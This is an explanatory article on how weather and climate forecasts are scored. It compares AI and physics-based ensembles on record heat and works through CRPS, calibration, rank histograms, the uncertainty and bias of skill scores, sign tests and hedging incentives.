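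Wessel and colleagues, whose 2026 study of record heat was discussed earlier, object that the comparison is unfair for another reason. A model that minimises squared error estimates the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES produces one physically possible outcome, which can overshoot as well as undershoot. When forecasts and observations are both normally distributed, a forecast that varies as much as the observations and has a correlation of 0.9 with them underestimates an extreme departure by 10% on average. The same forecast with its variability reduced to minimise squared error underestimates it by 19%. Smoothing alone can nearly double the shortfall, which grows in proportion to the size of the extreme.

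They therefore compare ensembles with ensembles, using AI models that forecast a range of outcomes. They tested two, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, on the record heat of 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 forecasts in the European centre's physics-based ensemble. The share was 9 to 17% for WeatherNext2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen. The AI ensembles were slightly larger, at 64 and 56 forecasts, but this cannot explain a difference this large. The averages of the AI ensembles also had a lower RMSE on the records, at 1.4 to 2.9°C compared with 2.8 to 4.1°C for the physics-based ensemble.

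The later AI models have therefore closed the gap for heat, at least in 2022. Their advantage was smaller against weather station readings, where 50 to 52% of the records were above every AI forecast and 62 to 63% were above every physics-based forecast.

This does not settle why the earlier models did badly. Smoothing should do the most damage in long-range forecasts, which are the most uncertain, but Zhang and colleagues found the widest gap at short lead times. When they varied the threshold for forecasting a record, which should largely cancel the effect of smoothing, HRES still gave fewer false alarms for the same share of records caught. However, Wessel and colleagues cite research in which AI models of this type held more information about extremes than physics-based ones after statistical correction. They accept, though, that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.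 Their study covers only heat in a single year, so the findings on cold and wind still hold for the models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

### Scoring a whole distribution

An ensemble gives a whole distribution of possible outcomes, so RMSE can judge only its average. The usual score for the whole distribution is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between the forecast distribution and the outcome:

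CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or lower. H(x) is the same probability for a perfect forecast, which is 0 when x is below the outcome and 1 otherwise. At each x, the squared difference between F(x) and H(x) is the Brier score for the event "x or lower", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every threshold.

Suppose a forecaster gives 10°C and 14°C equal chances and the temperature turns out to be 13°C. Between 10 and 13°C, F is 0.5 and H is 0, which contributes 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Between 13 and 14°C, F is 0.5 and H is 1, which contributes 1 × 0.5² = 0.25. Everywhere else F and H are equal, so the CRPS is 1°C. If a forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error, so a forecast of 12°C would also have scored 1°C. Single forecasts and distributions can therefore be compared on one scale.

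The CRPS is a proper score, so forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probabilities they believe. It also converts into a skill score in the usual way. For temperature three days ahead, Wessel and colleagues found that the CRPS was 25% lower for WeatherNext2 and 17% lower for WeatherGen than for the physics-based ensemble. Relative to that ensemble, WeatherNext2 therefore had a skill score of 0.25 and WeatherGen had one of 0.17.

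### High skill with bands that are too narrow

A forecast can have a good CRPS without being calibrated. Calibration, which many sources call reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibrated forecaster's 95% bands contain about 95% of outcomes. If the bands contain far fewer, the forecaster is overconfident, but this may barely lower the skill score.

Suppose that temperatures vary around their long-term average with a standard deviation of 5°C, and that a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1°C. All the distributions are normal. If the forecaster states a spread (standard deviation) of σ and the errors really have a standard deviation of τ, the expected CRPS is

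CRPS = √(2/π) × √(σ² + τ²) − σ/√π

For climatology, σ and τ are both 5, and the formula gives an expected CRPS of 2.82°C. For an honest forecaster both are 1, which gives 0.564°C and a skill of 1 − 0.564/2.82 = 0.80. An overconfident forecaster with the same errors states a spread of only 0.4°C, which raises the expected CRPS to 0.634°C and lowers the skill to 0.78.

The skill has fallen by only about 0.02, but the 95% bands now contain about 57% of outcomes. They extend 1.96 × 0.4 = 0.78°C on each side of the forecast.

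| Stated spread (°C) | CRPS skill | Share of outcomes inside the 95% bands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single number) | 0.72 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 57% |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 83% |
| 1.0 (honest) | 0.80 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 99.7% |
| 2.5 | 0.74 | Over 99.9% |

Most of the skill comes from having errors of 1°C instead of climatology's 5°C. The stated spread has little effect, since even a forecaster who gives no range scores 0.72.

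The penalty is also asymmetric. Understating the spread by a factor of 2.5 lowers skill by about 0.02, while overstating it by the same factor lowers skill by about 0.06. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz and Romano, 2025) proves that many proper scores, including the CRPS, have asymmetries of this kind. A forecaster who is unsure of the right spread can therefore do better on CRPS by choosing a narrower one.

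The ignorance score, which Wheatcroft prefers, rates the same forecasts very differently. Lower scores are better. The honest forecaster averages 2.05 bits, climatology 4.37 and the overconfident forecaster 4.51. The latter thus does worse than climatology despite a CRPS skill of 0.78, because it gives almost no probability to fairly ordinary errors. Overstating the spread by a factor of 2.5 raises the average much less, to 2.76 bits.

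The overconfidence makes no difference to a user who needs only the most likely level, but it can matter to one who acts on probabilities. Suppose a river will flood if it rises 2 units above its forecast level, and the forecaster's errors again have a standard deviation of 1 unit. The honest forecaster puts the chance of a flood at 2.3%, and the overconfident one puts it at about one in 3.5 million. Somebody who moves equipment whenever the chance exceeds 1% would move it if given the honest forecast, but not if given the overconfident one.

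Google's AI model for tropical cyclones seems to combine high skill with narrow probability ranges. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that it gives an extra day of warning. The University at Albany independently tested the model on 385 storms from June 2022 to May 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026). The model beat the US government's hurricane models at lead times of one to five days. It also matched existing tools at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 56 km/h within 24 hours, and gave fewer false alarms. But it tended to underestimate peak intensity, and its probability ranges were too narrow.

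One cause of narrow ranges is how such models learn. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google model that trains by minimising the CRPS. It learns how wide its ensemble should be from its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new weather, so the spread is too small. To compensate, the developers randomly switch off parts of the network. During training, they switch off the same parts for every forecast in an ensemble, so the model cannot rely on this to create spread. In real use, they switch off different parts for each forecast, which widens the ensemble.

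### How to check the bands

The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated bands. Measuring it requires many forecasts, because a single projection can only pass or fail a consistency test. Outcomes would fall outside the overconfident forecaster's 95% bands 43% of the time, despite a skill score of 0.78.

We can apply the same count to the past warming projections that Hausfather and colleagues tested. Ten of the 17 (59%) were consistent with observations, whereas about 16 should have been if the 95% intervals had allowed for every source of error. After the adjustment for forcing, 14 were consistent. This is only a rough check of calibration, because the projections cover overlapping years of the same observed warming and their errors are not independent.

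Coverage can also look right by accident. Suppose a forecaster issues equal numbers of 95% bands in summer and winter. If the summer bands contain every outcome and the winter bands contain only 90%, the overall coverage is 95%, although the summer bands are too wide and the winter bands too narrow.

A rank histogram gives more detail. For each forecast, the verifier sorts the ensemble members from lowest to highest and notes where the outcome falls among them. With nine members there are ten possible positions, from below all of them to above all of them. If the outcome behaves like one more member, each position is equally likely, and the histogram is flat over many forecasts. If the ensemble is too narrow, too many outcomes land at the ends and the histogram is U-shaped. An ensemble that is too wide gives a hump in the middle, and a biased one gives a slope.

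The verifier can divide a continuous forecast distribution into ten slices that should each contain 10% of outcomes. The table shows the lower five slices for the earlier example, and the upper five are a mirror image.

| Stated spread (°C) | Lowest slice | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (too narrow) | 30% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| 1.0 (honest) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
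| 2.5 (too wide) | 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 17% | 24% |

The histogram makes the overconfidence obvious. Three-fifths of the outcomes fall in the two outermost slices, which should contain only a fifth of them.

Wessel and colleagues used histograms of this kind for temperature forecasts in 2022. The physics-based ensemble was too narrow, mainly on the warm side, because the observed temperature was higher than every forecast far more often than it was lower than every forecast. The AI models looked well calibrated in their histograms.

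In a calibrated ensemble of 50 forecasts, about 2% of all outcomes should be above every one. The share should be higher among record temperatures, because choosing records also selects days that turned out hotter than expected. The high share of records above every physics-based forecast is therefore not a calibration test in itself.

Verifiers can also compare the ensemble's spread with the error of its average. In a large calibrated ensemble, the two should be about equal over many forecasts. The overconfident forecaster's ratio of spread to error is 0.4. For the physics-based ensemble, Wessel and colleagues found a ratio of 0.65 to 0.70 at short lead times, rising to about 0.88 after five days. If that ensemble's errors were normal and unbiased, its 95% bands would have contained about 80 to 83% of outcomes at short lead times and about 92% after five days.

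Observational error also lowers this ratio. If the true error and the spread are both 1°C and the observations have an error of 0.5°C, the measured error is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12°C and the ratio is 0.89. A calibrated ensemble would therefore look overconfident unless the verifier accounted for observational error.

The three checks mostly reflect ordinary weather, so a forecast that passes them can still be wrong about extremes. Wessel and colleagues used the physics-based ensemble's past errors to apply a standard statistical correction to it, which gave it the best ratio of spread to error of all the systems. The number of heat records that occurred, divided by the number the forecasts implied, was 1.48 before the correction and 0.72 after it. The ensemble therefore went from underestimating the chance of records to overestimating it. WeatherNext2's ratio of actual to implied records was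 0.97.

How the corrected ensemble compares with the AI models also depends on the measure. It missed about as few records as they did and had a similar RMSE on those records. But its Brier score for record heat three days ahead was only 14% lower than the raw ensemble's, while the AI models' scores were more than 20% lower. A forecast can catch more records by giving high temperatures too much probability, and only a score that also counts the days without records will penalise this.

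### Calibrated forecasts with no skill

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If a forecaster issues the climatological distribution every day, with a spread of 5°C, the 95% bands will contain 95% of outcomes, the histogram will be flat and the spread will equal the error. But the bands will always extend 9.8°C on each side of the average, and the skill relative to climatology will be zero.

JWGFVR calls the missing property sharpness, the tendency to forecast something more definite than the usual range. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so a forecast can be both sharp and wrong, like the overconfident one. Wessel and colleagues follow a common statistical rule that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. The honest forecaster's bands are a fifth as wide as climatology's but contain the same share of outcomes.

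The overconfident forecast is much easier to repair than climatology. Anyone with a record of its past errors can multiply its stated spread by 2.5, which restores the coverage to 95% and the skill to 0.80. No adjustment to climatology's bands would help, because its forecasts do not distinguish one day from the next. Bonavita and Geer therefore regard the ability to tell different outcomes apart as the more fundamental quality for model developers. People who have to act on an uncorrected forecast also need its stated bands to be right.

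## How uncertain the skill score itself is

A skill score is an estimate from a limited number of days or years, and its uncertainty can be large. Hausfather and colleagues gave the IPCC's 2001 projection a skill score of 0.81 for 2001–2017, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.98. The projection could therefore have been almost perfect or only slightly better than a forecast of no change.

### Where the intervals come from

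Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of temperature record. Both studies of past projections used five records, each with a slightly different trend. Natural variability adds more uncertainty, because one unusually warm or cool year near the end of a short record can tilt the fitted line. Supran and colleagues give this as the main reason for the wide intervals around their shortest projections. The response scores also depend on the real forcing, and both studies used 1,000 estimates of it. Combining these with the five temperature records gives 5,000 possible values of the observed response, and each produces its own score. Supran and colleagues report the median score and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

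The earlier study's exact calculation is hard to reconstruct. In January 2020, McKitrick reported that some equations in its supplement were wrong and did not match the published code. He doubted that the errors affected any important result, and Hausfather promised to make any necessary corrections.

The shape of the intervals follows from the formula. If m is the projected trend and o the observed one, the score is m/o for a projection that is too cool and 2 − m/o for one that is too warm. McKitrick puts the trend of the IPCC's 2001 projection at 0.167°C per decade. Its score would change with the observed trend as follows:

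| Observed trend (°C per decade) | Skill score |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 0.14 | 0.81 |
| 0.167 | 1.00 |
| 0.21 | 0.80 |
| 0.24 | 0.70 |

The score peaks at one when the projected and observed trends match, and it falls whether the observed trend is higher or lower, so uncertainty about the observed trend can only lower a perfect score. Suppose a projection of 0.17°C per decade exactly matches the best estimate of the observed trend, which has a standard error of 0.04. If a verifier draws many possible observed trends from that distribution, the median score is only 0.84, and the middle 90% of scores run from 0.37 to 0.99. This effect may have lowered the 2001 projection's score. In the one temperature record that McKitrick used, the observed trend was 0.17, which would give a score of 0.98 instead of the published median of 0.81.

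Supran and colleagues scored the IPCC's 2001 projection again with data up to 2019 and got 84%, with an interval from 60 to 98%. The lower end was far higher than in the earlier evaluation. Two more years of data should narrow the trend's uncertainty by only about 15%, so differences in method probably also contributed.

None of these intervals accounts for the choice of reference forecast. They show how much a skill score measured against a no-change forecast might vary with different data, but a score measured against a forecast that continues the trend could fall well outside them.

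### Narrow intervals can mislead

A skill score can have a narrow interval even when the observations are imprecise. Rasool and Schneider's 1971 projection has a score of 0.19, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.25. Scenario B of Hansen's 1988 forecast has a score of 0.48, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.77, more than seven times as wide.

Converting the scores back into trends removes the difference. Rasool and Schneider's projection was too cool, and its interval corresponds to between 0.16 and 0.25 times the observed warming. Scenario B was too warm, and its interval corresponds to between 1.23 and 1.92 times the observed warming. In both cases the upper figure is about 1.56 times the lower one, so the observed trends are equally uncertain in relative terms. A projection that is much too cool has a small score, so even changing that score by half moves it only slightly.

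### Why the interval cannot replace the consistency test

It is tempting to read the interval as a test, and to call a projection consistent with observations if its interval is high enough. Two projections show why this fails:

| Projection | Skill score | Interval | Result of the consistency test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC 1990 | 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.87 | Consistent |
| Schneider and Thompson 1981 | 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.94 | Too warm |

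Schneider and Thompson's projection has the higher score, and both ends of its interval are higher, but it is the one that failed.

Checking whether the interval includes one does not work either. A score reaches one only if the observed trend equals the projected trend, so the upper end of the interval is always slightly below one. For the 17 projections that Hausfather and colleagues tested, no interval goes above 0.99.

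The upper end of the interval is still a useful clue to whether a projection passed the consistency test. It is at least 0.95 for nine of the ten projections that passed and at most 0.94 for all seven that failed. The tenth, the IPCC's 1990 projection, passed even though its whole interval is on the warm side, implying that it projected between 1.13 and 1.71 times the observed warming. One possible reason is that only the consistency test takes the forecast's own uncertainty into account. The intervals may also cover less than 95% of the possible scores, as those of Supran and colleagues do.

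The 1990 projection was a close case. McKitrick applied a different test, designed for data in which each year resembles the last. The projection passed against the Cowtan and Way temperature record but failed against three others. Scenario B, which failed in the original study, passed McKitrick's test against the Cowtan and Way record. A result near the threshold can therefore depend on the choice of test or temperature record.

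The skill score also discards the sign of the error. The IPCC's 1995 projection scored 0.73 and was too cool, with a trend of 0.13°C per decade compared with an observed 0.19 in McKitrick's figures. Schneider and Thompson's scored 0.76 and was too warm. The scores are similar, but the models would need corrections in opposite directions. An interval around the difference, m − o, keeps the sign and shows whether the difference could be zero.

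### Small samples make skill scores too low

Skill scores from a few cases are also biased. Wheatcroft shows this with two equally good forecasts, whose true relative skill is zero. To see why, suppose that luck gives one forecast an MSE of 1 and the other an MSE of 2. The skill is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 if the forecast under test was the lucky one, and 1 − 2/1 = −1 if the reference was. These outcomes are equally likely, but they average −0.25 instead of zero.

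To derive the general result, assume that both forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with the same variance and an average of zero. Their MSEs over N cases are U for the forecast and V for the reference. The ratio U/V then follows a standard distribution, the F distribution with N and N degrees of freedom, which has a mean of N/(N − 2). The expected skill is therefore

E(SS) = 1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2)

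The table adds the range that would contain 95% of the scores.

| Number of cases | Expected skill on MSE | Middle 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.25 | −2.72 to 0.73 |
| 52 | −0.04 | −0.73 to 0.42 |
| 500 | −0.004 | −0.19 to 0.16 |

The skill score's bias matters much less than its spread. With ten cases, a forecast that is no better than the reference can easily score 0.5 by chance. With 52 cases, such as a year of weekly forecasts, the bias is only −0.04, but such a forecast can still easily score 0.3 or −0.4 by chance.

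The bias is also smaller for scores based on RMSE, about −0.06 for ten cases and −0.01 for 52. The median score is zero for any number of cases, because each forecast is equally likely to have the lower MSE. The average is negative only because chance can lower a score much further than it can raise it.

Wheatcroft found the same kind of bias in a simulation of probability forecasts. Skill scores based on the Brier score and the ignorance score were biased, but the plain difference between the two forecasts' scores was not. Wheatcroft warns that a test based on the skill score would too often find the reference forecast superior, and recommends testing the plain difference instead.

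A small ensemble causes a similar problem. Suppose an ensemble has m members, each drawn at random from climatology, and the forecast probability of rain is the share of members with rain. On average, the members are right about how often it rains, but the share varies by chance from day to day. This makes the expected Brier score 1 + 1/m times that of climatology, so the skill relative to climatology is −1/m. An ensemble of ten would score −0.10, and a modestly skilful ensemble of that size could appear to have no skill. Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* discusses attempts to correct this problem.

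### Resampling the cases

A verifier usually has only one set of forecasts, but can estimate how much the score could have varied by resampling the cases, a method known as the bootstrap. The verifier draws N cases at random from the N available, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores serves as an interval.

The ten days of temperature forecasts from the first section have an MSE skill score of 0.80 against a constant forecast of 14°C. Drawing ten days from them with replacement changes the score. Days 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 give 0.71. Days 1, 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 10 give 0.84, mainly because day 1, when the constant forecast was wrong by 15°C, is counted twice.

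Each draw must keep the forecast's error and the reference's error for the same day together. If neighbouring days have similar errors, the verifier should draw blocks of consecutive days, since drawing single days would make the interval too narrow. Resampling also cannot show how the forecaster would do in weather that the sample lacks. Temperatures over these ten days went from −1°C to 24°C, so the sample cannot show how the forecaster would do in a month of steady temperatures.

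Researchers can resample model runs in the same way. Thomas, Woollings and Dunstone used an ensemble of hindcasts, which are forecasts of past periods made afterwards. They picked one member at random for each year from 1981 to 2022 and repeated this to produce 10,000 possible trends. Earlier studies had compared the observed trend only with the ensemble average, which smooths out short-term variability and so hides its contribution to errors in the trend.

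### Comparing two forecasts case by case

When two forecasts have different MSEs, the difference could be luck. The usual tests for this assume that the two MSEs come from independent samples. They rarely do, because both forecasts are for the same weather and tend to have large errors on the same days. DelSole and Tippett, in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, warn that ignoring this dependence leads to serious biases.

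They recommend a simpler method, the sign test. The verifier counts how often forecast A was closer to the outcome than forecast B, dropping any ties. If the two forecasts are equally good, each case is like the toss of a fair coin. With ten cases, A needs at least nine wins for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, because one forecast or the other would win eight or more by chance about 11% of the time. With 50 cases, A needs at least 33 wins.

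The ten temperature forecasts were closer to the observed temperature than the constant 14°C forecast on seven days, further away on two and equally close on one. Leaving out the tie, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur by chance about 18% of the time if the two forecasts were equally good. Despite the skill score of 0.80, the sign test cannot rule out that they are.

The sign test gives this cautious result partly because it ignores the size of the errors. The forecaster's two losses were by only 1°C each, while the largest wins were by 9°C. Ignoring size prevents one extreme day from deciding the outcome, but it also leaves out information that many users care about. A forecast that wins nine days out of ten by 0.1°C and loses the tenth by 10°C would pass the sign test but have a far worse MSE than the reference.

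DelSole and Tippett plot the wins and losses as a path that goes up one step for each win and down one for each loss. If the forecasts are equally good, the path is a random walk, and after N cases it has a 95% chance of being within about 2√N steps of zero. After 100 cases, that limit is 20 steps, or 60 wins and 40 losses. A change in the path's slope shows roughly when one forecast became better or worse relative to the other.

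They tried this on forecasts of tropical Pacific sea temperature made 2.5 months ahead. After correcting each model for its average error in 1982–98, they found that one American model, CFSv2, was significantly worse than all the others within a few years of 1999. Other researchers had traced the fault to new satellite data that entered the system in October 1998. Over 1999–2014, a simple regression on past temperatures was significantly better than every climate model except two Canadian ones.

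The sign test assumes that the cases are independent, but monthly forecasts are not. A model that does well in one month of an El Niño will probably do well in the next, so a long run of wins may reflect a single event. DelSole and Tippett accept this and apply the test anyway. They argue that a persistent advantage is useful because a forecaster can give more weight to the model that has recently done better. That is a sensible use of the result, but the dependence between months makes a significant difference weaker evidence that one model is better in general.

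Dependence is an even bigger problem for projections of global warming. All 17 projections in the study by Hausfather and colleagues beat a forecast of no change, but their periods overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 17 separate tests. The chance of all 17 doing better, or all 17 doing worse, by luck is therefore higher than the one in 65,536 it would be if they were independent.

### Averaging scores and pooling errors

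There are two ways to summarise skill over several cases. A verifier can calculate a score for each case and average the scores, or can add up the errors first and calculate one score from the totals. The results can be completely different. Two days from the temperature forecasts are enough to show this:

| | Squared error of the forecast | Squared error of the constant 14°C | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
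| Day 4 | 4 | 1 | −3.00 |
| Day 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Average of the two scores | | | −1.0 |
| Score from the total errors | 5 | 101 | 0.95 |

On day 4 the forecaster was wrong by 2°C, while the constant forecast happened to be wrong by only 1°C. In the average of the daily scores, that small loss outweighs the forecaster's very large win on day 10, but it hardly affects the score calculated from the totals. Over all ten days, the average of the daily scores is 0.13, while the score from the totals is 0.80.

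The score from the totals is an average of the separate scores, with each case weighted by the reference's error. Day 10 therefore has 100 times the weight of day 4. A plain average weights every case equally, so a case with a tiny reference error can dominate, because its score can be hugely negative. For single days, adding up the errors first is clearly better. For whole regions or seasons, a plain average may be preferable, because otherwise the places with the most variable weather would dominate the result. Adding up errors doesn't create the false skill that Hamill and Juras found, as long as the reference for each place is its own climatology.

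Hausfather et al. and Supran et al. both average the scores of separate projections. Weighting each score by its observed trend would probably make little difference, because these trends are fairly similar. One bad score can still lower the average. Without the 1977 projection, which scored −22%, the average for the projections that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists reported would be 73% instead of 67%.

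### When a skill score rewards dishonest probabilities

Like the CRPS, the Brier score is proper, so it rewards honest probabilities. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that a skill score built from a proper score is often improper. This happens when the reference is the event's frequency in the same sample being scored. The skill score then divides the forecaster's error by a number that depends on the outcomes, so some outcomes count more than others.

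Suppose that it rained on one of the first three days of a four-day trial, and that the forecaster believes the chance of rain on the last day is 50%. If it rains, the sample frequency is 2/4 and the reference's Brier score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it stays dry, the frequency is 1/4 and the reference's Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. An error on a dry day is divided by the smaller number and so costs more. The forecaster can reduce the expected cost by stating a lower probability of rain, and the best choice is

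0.1875 / (0.1875 + 0.25) = 0.43

Saying 43% while believing 50% raises the forecaster's expected skill by only about 0.006, even in this tiny trial. The incentive shrinks quickly as the sample grows. If the trial lasts 100 days and it rained on 33 of the first 99, the best forecast for the last day is 49.6%.

The incentive disappears if the climatology comes from separate data, such as earlier years. The reference's long-run error is then a fixed number, and dividing by a fixed number cannot change which forecast is best. Jolliffe and Stephenson also show that the Brier skill score becomes proper in the limit of a very large sample. Hedging is therefore mainly a concern in short trials and contests that take their reference from their own results.
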